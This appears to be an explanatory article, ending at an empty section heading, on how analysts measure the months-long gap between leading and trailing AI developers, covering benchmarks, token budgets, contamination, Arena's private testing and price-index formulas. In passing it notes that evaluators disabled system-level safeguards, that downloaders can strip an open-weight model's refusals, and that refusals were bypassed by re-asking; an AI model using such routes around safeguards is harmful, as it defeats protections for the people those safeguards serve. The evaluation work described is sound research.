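# How to measure the gap between leading and trailing AI developers

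## What it means for one AI developer to be behind another

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) developers usually estimate how many months one company, or one country's companies, is behind another in building the most capable systems. To make such an estimate, an analyst has to choose which systems to compare, how to test them, how to combine the results, and how to convert a difference in results into a length of time. The estimates that analysts published in 2026 for roughly the same rivals range from a few weeks to most of a year.

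The systems being compared are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or work through longer tasks. A *model* here means one particular version, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is often the percentage of tasks the model solves. Some benchmarks use votes instead. On the public website Arena, people choose the better of two models' answers, and Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

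### Who measures the gap, and who uses the figure

Five organisations produce most of the estimates that others quote. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tracked since 2023 how well models can break into computer systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, charts each country's best score over time in its *AI Trends*. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) covers the subject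 in its yearly AI Index. Individuals also compute gaps from these organisations' public data, sometimes within days of a new model's release.

People plan around the size of the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats it as the time defenders of computer networks have to prepare, using the best models, before attackers get equally good ones without safeguards. Politicians and executives see it as a different kind of safety margin. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind, until a Chinese model, Kimi K3, did unexpectedly well on several tests in July 2026.

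### Three gaps on one chart

The *frontier* of a group of developers is the best score that any of the group's models had reached by a given date. The group can be a single firm, all the developers in a country, or all the developers who release their models in a certain way, such as with open weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls. The *leader* is the group with the higher frontier, and the *trailer* is the group with the lower one.

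The choice of groups alone changes the measured gap. In March 2026 the best model on Arena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a rating of 1,503. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares it with three trailing models. The best model from a rival American firm, xAI, was 8 points lower, the best Chinese model 39 points lower and the best open-weight model 49 points lower. The last two comparisons overlap considerably because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but they are still distinct, since the top Chinese model on that list was not the top open-weight one.

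The gap between two groups of developers can be measured in months on a chart with time along the bottom and benchmark scores up the side. Each group has one line, its frontier, which shows the best score its models have reached so far. The line stays flat until the group releases a better model, then jumps on the day of that release. It never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. The two lines look like staircases, one above the other. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses step lines of this kind for its best-so-far models.

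The chart shows two measures of how far the trailer is behind the leader. The *score gap* is the vertical distance between their lines on a given date. The *lag* is the horizontal distance between the lines at a given score, which is the time between the leader first reaching that score and the trailer first reaching it. *Matched dates* are the two dates on which the leader and trailer first reached the same score on the same test. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

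The third gap is the difference in what the two developers charge for equal performance, so measuring it also requires knowing what each model costs to run. The leader's model in this comparison is usually older or smaller than its best one, because its best model by definition scores higher than any of the trailing developer's models.

These three can move in different directions at once. In an invented example, the leader reaches a score of 50 in month 6, 60 in month 12 and 80 in month 16. The trailer reaches 50 in month 14 and 60 in month 18.

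| | Month 14 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best score | 60 | 80 |
| Trailer's best score | 50 | 60 |
| Score gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Month in which the leader first had the trailer's score | 6 | 12 |
| Lag | 8 months | 6 months |
| Cost per task, leader's model with the trailer's score | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per task, trailer's best model | $1.00 | $2.50 |

Over these four months, the score gap doubles, the lag shortens by a quarter, and the trailing developer goes from being the cheaper supplier to the more expensive one. It would be correct to say that the leader is pulling away, that the trailing developer is catching up, or that the trailing developer has lost its price advantage. The leader's jump to 80 widens the score gap but doesn't affect the lag, which in month 18 depends only on when the leader passed 60.

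The same is true of real data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model as the time since a closed model reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and this nine-point gap cannot be worked out from the 3.4-month lag alone.

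CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, measured all three gaps and found the model behind in score and time but more often than not ahead on cost. On a scale that combines its benchmarks, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. It put the lag at about eight months because DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. To compare cost, CAISI picked an American model of similar ability, the small GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 points. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

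### Looking back and looking forward

"Eight months behind" can mean two things. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader reached the trailing developer's current level. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the trailing developer will take to reach the leader's current level. On the chart, the backward-looking lag is a horizontal line running left from the trailing developer's latest step to the leader's staircase. The forward-looking lag is a line running right from the leader's latest step, and it has no endpoint yet because the trailing developer has not reached that level.

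Only the backward-looking lag can be observed today, because both of its dates are in the past. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, and its size depends on the pace the forecaster assumes for the trailer. In the invented case, the trailer gained 10 points between months 14 and 18, but the data up to month 18 can't establish whether that pace will continue. If it does, the trailer will need another eight months to get from 60 to 80. If each 10 points takes six months instead of four, it will need twelve.

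The two lags also need not be equal. A fair comparison counts the forward-looking lag from month 16, when the leader reached its present level. At the faster pace, the trailer reaches that level in month 26, so the forward-looking lag is ten months, while the backward-looking lag is six. The difference is four months because the trailer will take eight months to go from 60 to 80, and the leader took four. In general, the forward-looking lag counted this way is longer than the backward-looking lag if the trailer covers the next stretch more slowly than the leader did, and shorter if it covers it faster.

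In July 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags on the ECI scale in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 fell between two American models, which gave a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, the analyst estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected organisations in April. Extending the trend of Chinese models as a group gave a date in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, while extending the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. The forward-looking figures are about twice the backward-looking ones and much less certain. The range around the 11-month figure ran from about 9 to 14 months, even assuming that the past trend continues. As scaling01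 notes, people who mention "the gap" typically mean the backward-looking one, but many of the worries behind the question are about the future. For example, a network defender who wants to know how long until attackers can download a model as good as today's best needs the forward-looking lag. The backward-looking lag answers that question only if the trailing developer keeps improving at the leader's past pace.

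### What price statistics have to do with it

Economists have long had to combine many unlike things into one number and compare it over time, and they have names for the problems that arise.

An *index number* combines many prices, or many scores, into a single figure using a stated formula and stated weights. Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread at $3 and two packets of coffee at $10 every month, for a total of $50. A year later, bread still costs $3 but coffee costs $15, so the same basket costs $60. If the index was set at 100 in the first year, it is now 120, a 20% rise. A second household pays the same prices but buys fifteen loaves and one packet of coffee. Its basket goes from $55 to $60, so its index is only 109. Both indexes are correct, and they differ only because the households give bread and coffee different weights, meaning the quantity of each item in the basket.

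*Quality adjustment* corrects a price index for changes in the quality of the goods it tracks. Suppose a computer costs $1,000 this year, the same as last year's model, but is faster and has more memory. If a machine as good as the new one would have cost $1,250 last year, a buyer now gets the same computing for 20% less, and the index should show that fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) once made such corrections for desktop computers using a database of 250 to 300 component values, which it updated every month. The corrections can turn an apparent price rise into a fall. In one example from BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a larger, sharper television at $1,250 replaces a $250 one, a 400% increase in price. BLS estimates that the better set would have cost $1,345 in the earlier period, so the index shows a fall of 7.1%.

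Comparing AI models by their benchmark scores raises two problems. First, no single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so analysts combine several and choose how much weight to give each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). A developer whose models are strong at coding would do better if coding counted for more. Second, benchmarks go out of date. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, it no longer distinguishes good models from very good ones, and analysts must replace it with a harder test.

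The basket of tests is harder to combine into one number than the basket of groceries, because test scores have no common unit. Grocery prices are all in dollars, and surveys of household spending supply the weights. Ten points on a school mathematics competition don't measure the same thing as ten points on a set of hacking tasks, and even on one test, going from 50 to 60 may be easier or harder than going from 80 to 90.

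Comparing models on cost requires adjusting for quality. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, but the price per token is hard to interpret without knowing how good the model is and how many tokens it uses on a task. To compare cost per task, AISI counted only the hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

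Computing a lag is like adjusting a price for quality. It compares the dates when two developers reached the same performance, much as BLS compares two prices for the same television. The lag is only as reliable as the match in performance. If two models tie in mathematics but one writes much worse software, the lag between them holds only for mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a mild example. The model came out in June 2026. Across all of CAISI's benchmarks, it performed similarly to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. On the hacking benchmarks, its closest match was an American model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

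## Choosing the models, settings and tests to compare

CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, its staff had to choose which American models to include, how to run each model and which tests to use. Each of these choices affects the measured gap, sometimes by more than the size of the gap itself.

### Which models count, and from what date

An evaluator can compare developers' best publicly available models, or their best models overall, including unreleased ones. The results can differ a lot, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. Outsiders can make the second comparison only if developers let them test unreleased models.

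Anthropic put a first early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners, for defensive security work. CAISI included Mythos Preview in its GLM-5.2 assessment. One test in that assessment, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 (the best generally available model in the comparison) scored 40.7%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The gap is therefore 19 points if only generally available models count, and 36 if Mythos Preview counts too. On CAISI's other hacking test, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview doesn't change the gap.

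Adding a stronger model at the top leaves the backward-looking lag alone but changes the forward-looking one, and the analyst also has to decide when to start the clock. In scaling01's projection, Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level, about 161 on the ECI, on 7 March 2027. Three starting dates give three different lags:

| Starting date | What happened | Lag to 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
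| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff began using an early version | 12.4 months |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 11.0 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which scores about 160 | 8.9 months |

scaling01 used the April date for two reasons. The February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described, and outsiders don't know when other models became available internally. The second reason matters more. An analyst who uses an internal date for one developer and a release date for the other counts one developer's delay and ignores the other's.

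Even when release dates are used for both developers, the delays before release cancel out only if they are equal. Suppose the leader uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the trailer does so for two. The lag between the announcements is then four weeks shorter than the lag between first internal uses. scaling01 guesses that American developers' more thorough safety testing could hide about a month of their lead. The date training finished would better indicate what each developer can build, but that date is unclear for Mythos Preview.

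An open-weight model has one more date, the day its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month, so counting from their release adds about two weeks to the model's lag. AISI planned to test the model only once the weights were out. The weights' release date is the right one for network defenders, because attackers have to download the model before they can strip its safeguards.

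By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report. Mills cites more than two dozen sources. Some of the evidence is public, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the leaders do that while trailing developers keep releasing their best models, the gap between public models will shrink even if the gap between the best existing models is growing. In July, scaling01 suggested that held-back models explained much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. Testing this would require scores for unreleased models from both American and Chinese developers.

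### How to run each model

Most recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator decides whether to switch this on. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, switching it on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Leaving reasoning off would change the gap between these two models by more than ten points. Once reasoning was on, raising the reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added about two points at most. The models rarely needed the extra tokens, since at the medium setting they used a fifth of their allowance or less.

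On longer tasks, such as writing software or breaking into a simulated network, the total number of tokens a model may use before the evaluator stops it matters more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. A software benchmark whose usual budget was already large gained 0.3 points. A medical benchmark with a small usual budget also gained 0.3 points, so a small budget doesn't always lower scores much.

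Newer models usually did better at the large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could finish hacking tasks 80% of the time if they would take a person up to about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, that limit rose to about four hours. A small token budget should therefore hide part of the leader's advantage, provided the leader's models make better use of extra tokens. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that changing the budget can even reverse the order of models.

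It is less clear that token budgets affect the gap between open and closed models, because McFadyen and colleagues tested no open-weight models. AISI compared the two groups on hacking tasks, then raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, so the budget didn't change the lag, at least on those tasks.

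The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep revising their answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25 points from the first submission when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they weren't. A developer that publishes its best score after many tries next to a rival's first-try score will look better than it should.

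A model working on a long task also needs *agent software*, which gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching this software changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Weaker models seem to depend more on the software. If so, giving every model the same basic software will tend to widen the gap. Evaluators can instead pick the best software for each model, but then they may tune it to the test, and it becomes hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model.

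The wording of the instructions can affect scores more than the choice of model does. CAISI ran its three mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only about one point on each of these benchmarks, so with a different prompt CAISI would have reported a gap several times as large. On other tests the wording may hardly matter. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with one open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the variation Epoch AI saw when repeating the same set-up.

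Evaluators use different settings, so their scores don't belong on the same chart unless someone has checked that they agree. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the prompt, the agent software and the token budget. An analyst who took the leading model's score from CAISI and the trailing model's from its developer would make the gap look too small.

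Safeguards affect the score because a model that refuses a task fails it. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards used in the public versions, which are protections outside the model, such as programs that screen requests. Turning them off gives a better estimate of what the leader can build, and probably a wider gap on hacking tasks than an ordinary customer would find. CAISI left every model's trained-in refusals in place. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove those, so an attacker may get more out of it than CAISI did. Refusals hardly affected AISI's results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro only occasionally refused a hacking task and AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

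### Who runs an open-weight model

Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, but not all do it well. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts, the scores varied. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off early. On one service, a model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the chosen level never reached it. Hosts also had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with an older Qwen model.

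Nearly all of these faults lower the score, so they make open-weight developers look further behind than they are. The effect is probably largest just after a release, when most people want to know the lag. Epoch AI's experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat because it counted technical errors as wrong answers, which Epoch AI normally avoids in its published results. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also describes widespread differences between other hosts' results and the company's own, and traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings. Moonshot has an interest in blaming the hosts, but Epoch AI, which doesn't, found similar faults.

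Evaluators could avoid these hosts by using the developer's own service, but they would then be sending the developer their questions, which is a serious drawback for a private test, whose questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models?* lists Epoch AI and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, among the evaluators that use other hosts for this reason. Bad hosting is therefore most likely to lower an open-weight model's score on the tests that are best protected from leaks.

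CAISI avoided both problems by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To check for mistakes, it reproduced the scores Z.ai published on two benchmarks.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is *saturated* when both models get nearly everything right, and the score gap is then close to zero however different the models are. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, most benchmarks stay useful for only months. Two models also look equal on a test so hard that both score near zero.

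CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters for a single pair of models:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 95.5% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 100.0% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
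| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74.5% | 79.0% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Public | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

The mathematics tests show little or no gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview because both models score near the maximum. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored above Mythos Preview, which got 95.0%. On FrontierScience, both models have plenty of room to improve, and the gap is still under five points. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to be closer to Mythos Preview in science than in hacking.

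The largest gap is on PortBench, the only private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. This could be because Z.ai trained on the public tests, or because the tests differ in subject and difficulty. The first explanation is weakened by CTF-Archive, where the questions are public and the gap is nearly as large.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

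Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem known as *contamination*. A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble the benchmark's. That may teach it something useful, but its score will rise by more than its ability on other work. Both kinds of training shift the measured gap in favour of the developer that does more of them.

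In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how training on questions similar to a test's affects a model's score. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, varying the share that came from the voting website Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions of the kind Arena's users ask. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data, even though the experiment didn't involve leaked answers. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

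Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard and Arena rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 98.6%. But two tests can agree about ordinary models and disagree about one that a developer has trained for one of the tests, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that the result carries over.

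Rerunning a test doesn't reveal contamination. Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores on GPQA closely match its independent runs, which is good evidence that those developers don't inflate their results. But Epoch AI uses the same public questions, so a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both sets of runs.

### Choosing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues focused on Arena itself, then called Chatbot Arena, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which the paper discloses had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, saw the scores and published only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

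Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model to Arena twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two versions that differed scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Arena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually remove the effect of luck on its score.

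The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and it estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Even 11 points would have been enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, when their best models were 8 points apart. Closing the 39-point gap to the best Chinese model would have required a gain closer to the simulated 50 or 100 points.

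Private testing can make the gap between closed and open-weight developers look larger or smaller, depending on who does it. Google tested 10 private versions in early 2025, almost all of its closed Gemini models, which would make closed developers look further ahead. Meta's 27 private versions had the opposite effect, because Llama is open-weight.

Access to data more clearly favoured the developers of closed models. Developers can collect the questions that Arena's users put to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of that disagreement comes from definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two groups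 make up 38.6%.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Developers who want a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena did not adopt two other changes that Singh and colleagues had asked for, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions tested, for example at three per developer at a time. Developers may still test several versions and see the results privately, so the preliminary label is the main protection against a lucky score.

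### What private tests can and can't fix

The main reason to use private tests is that developers can't train on questions that only the evaluator has seen. *How far behind are open models?* finds a longer lag for open-weight models on private benchmarks than on public ones. The analysis suggests that open-weight developers filter benchmark questions out of their training data less carefully, or train more directly for the public tests.

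But a private test doesn't prevent a developer from training on the same kind of task. Many private benchmarks use tasks that a computer can check automatically, and developers like to train on such tasks for the same reason. The analysis therefore speculates that open-weight models are even further behind on real work than on private tests, since the large closed developers have more business customers and more varied training data.

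Some private tests are also not fully private, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to a service that its developer controls. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, calls the set it uses for this purpose semi-private and warns that it could leak. Open-weight models are usually tested through other hosts, so their developers are less likely to receive the questions. A leak is therefore more likely to help the leader and make the gap look too large.

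FrontierMath has a similar problem. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of its problems, although Epoch AI runs the tests. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, but any advantage would go to a closed developer and widen the measured gap. CAISI could keep PortBench away from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It couldn't do this with GPT-5.5, which it could reach only through a cloud service.

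## Combining many test scores into one number

The gap between two models varies from test to test, so anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how much each test counts. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests by their results.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
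|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
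| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

Three reasonable ways of averaging these scores give very different gaps:

| Method | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek | Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tests count equally | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |
| The five domains count equally | 20.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Without CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 4.0 points | −0.7 points |

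Three of the nine tests are in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 leads by only two points on average. Weighting the domains equally, rather than the tests, lowers mathematics' share of the result from a third to a fifth and raises the share of hacking, where the gap is 39 points, from a ninth to a fifth. The last row leaves out the three tests on which DeepSeek's model scored below 50%, and there DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

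The hacking score is also the least certain. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the whole set. If the true score were ten points higher, the gap to GPT-5.5 would shrink by 1.1 points when tests are weighted equally and by 2.0 points when domains are weighted equally.

### Whose tasks should set the weights

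Price statisticians face the same choice when a household's shopping changes along with prices. They have two standard formulas, named after Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche, and a compromise named after Irving Fisher:

- Laspeyres index = Σ p₁q₀ ÷ Σ p₀q₀
- Paasche index = Σ p₁q₁ ÷ Σ p₀q₁
- Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Here p₀ and p₁ are a good's prices in the first and second periods, q₀ and q₁ are the quantities bought, and Σ means "add up over all goods". The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the first period's quantities at each period's prices, and the Paasche index does the same for the second period's quantities. The Fisher index is their *geometric mean*, the square root of their product.

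Suppose the two households in the earlier bread and coffee example are one household, which switches from ten loaves and two packets of coffee to fifteen loaves and one packet when coffee becomes more expensive. The old basket's index of 120 is then the Laspeyres index, and the new basket's index of 109 is the Paasche index. The Fisher index is 114.

A price index can be adapted to compare AI developers by replacing the two periods with two developers, the prices with test scores and the quantities with numbers of tasks. A Laspeyres-type comparison weights each kind of task by how often the leading developer's users need it done, while a Paasche-type comparison uses the needs of the trailing developer's users. A Fisher-type comparison takes the geometric mean of the two results.

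Suppose people use the models for only two things, porting software (as in PortBench) and answering science questions (as in FrontierScience). Porting makes up 80% of GPT-5.5's use and 20% of DeepSeek's, and science questions make up the rest. These shares are invented, but the scores are from CAISI.

| Weights | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek as a share of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's users | 78.2 | 50.0 | 64% |
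| DeepSeek's users | 78.8 | 68.0 | 86% |
| Geometric mean of the two shares | | | 74% |

People probably tend to choose a developer whose models are good at what they need. If so, a comparison that weights tests by what one developer's users do will favour that developer. A company choosing a model should instead weight the tests by its own mix of tasks. None of the three indexes described below takes its weights from records of what people do with the models.

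For real prices, the choice of formula can matter a lot. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) compared a traditional Laspeyres index with a Törnqvist index, which is similar to Fisher's and also uses spending from both periods. In the groups of consumer goods studied, the Törnqvist index rose more slowly, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year. The Törnqvist index was also adjusted for quality, so the weights account for only part of the difference.

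### Checks that a good index should pass

Economists judge index formulas by simple consistency checks, and three of them apply directly to AI comparisons.

A change of units shouldn't change the result. A household's coffee bill is the same whether the shop prices coffee by the pound or the kilogram, because the price and the quantity change together. But when test scores are combined, the result can depend on how each test is scaled. For example, Artificial Analysis includes in its index an office-work test, AA-Briefcase, whose results are chess-style ratings. The company subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000, and gives the test a weight of 15%, so a 200-point lead adds 1.5 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points, even though the stated weight would still be 15%.

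Swapping the two developers should invert the ratio of their scores, but with Laspeyres-type weights it doesn't. In the invented example, DeepSeek's score is 64% of GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5 should score 1.56 times as high as DeepSeek. But if DeepSeek is the starting point, its users set the weights, and the ratio is only 1.16. The Fisher-type comparison passes this check because it uses both sets of weights whichever developer comes first.

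Comparisons among three or more developers should also agree with one another. If A leads B by 10 points and B leads C by 5, A should lead C by 15. The Fisher-type comparison can fail this requirement because it uses a different set of users for each pair of developers. A simple average can also fail it if pairs are compared on different tests. For example, GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2. On the other eight tests, it trails GPT-5.5 by 14.75 points and DeepSeek's model by 2.63, which implies that GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by 12.1 points, but comparing those two directly on all nine tests gives a lead of 14.4.

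An analyst can pass the last two checks by using the same tests and weights for every developer. The weights then won't exactly fit any developer's users, but a ranking of ten companies would be hard to interpret if the tests and weights changed for each pair of companies.

### Plain averages and geometric means

A plain average, or *arithmetic mean*, of success rates is easy to interpret as the share of tasks a model would solve if every test had the same number of tasks. A strong result on one test fully makes up for a weak result on another, so scores of 10 and 90 average 50, the same as two scores of 50.

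A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, the ninth root for nine tests. It is lower when scores are uneven. 50 and 50 have the same arithmetic mean as 10 and 90, but their geometric means are 50 and 30. On CAISI's nine tests, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers GPT-5.5's result only from 86.6 to 85.9. DeepSeek's model has more uneven scores, so its result falls from 72.1 to 67.4, and the gap grows from 14.4 points to 18.6.

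The geometric mean also passes the units check in one respect. If a tester doubles everyone's scores on one test, both developers' means rise by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But a single zero makes the whole mean zero, and zeros aren't rare on hard tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of browser attack on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. If that result were included as a separate test, Kimi K3's geometric mean would be zero, however well it did on everything else.

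### When new tests replace old ones

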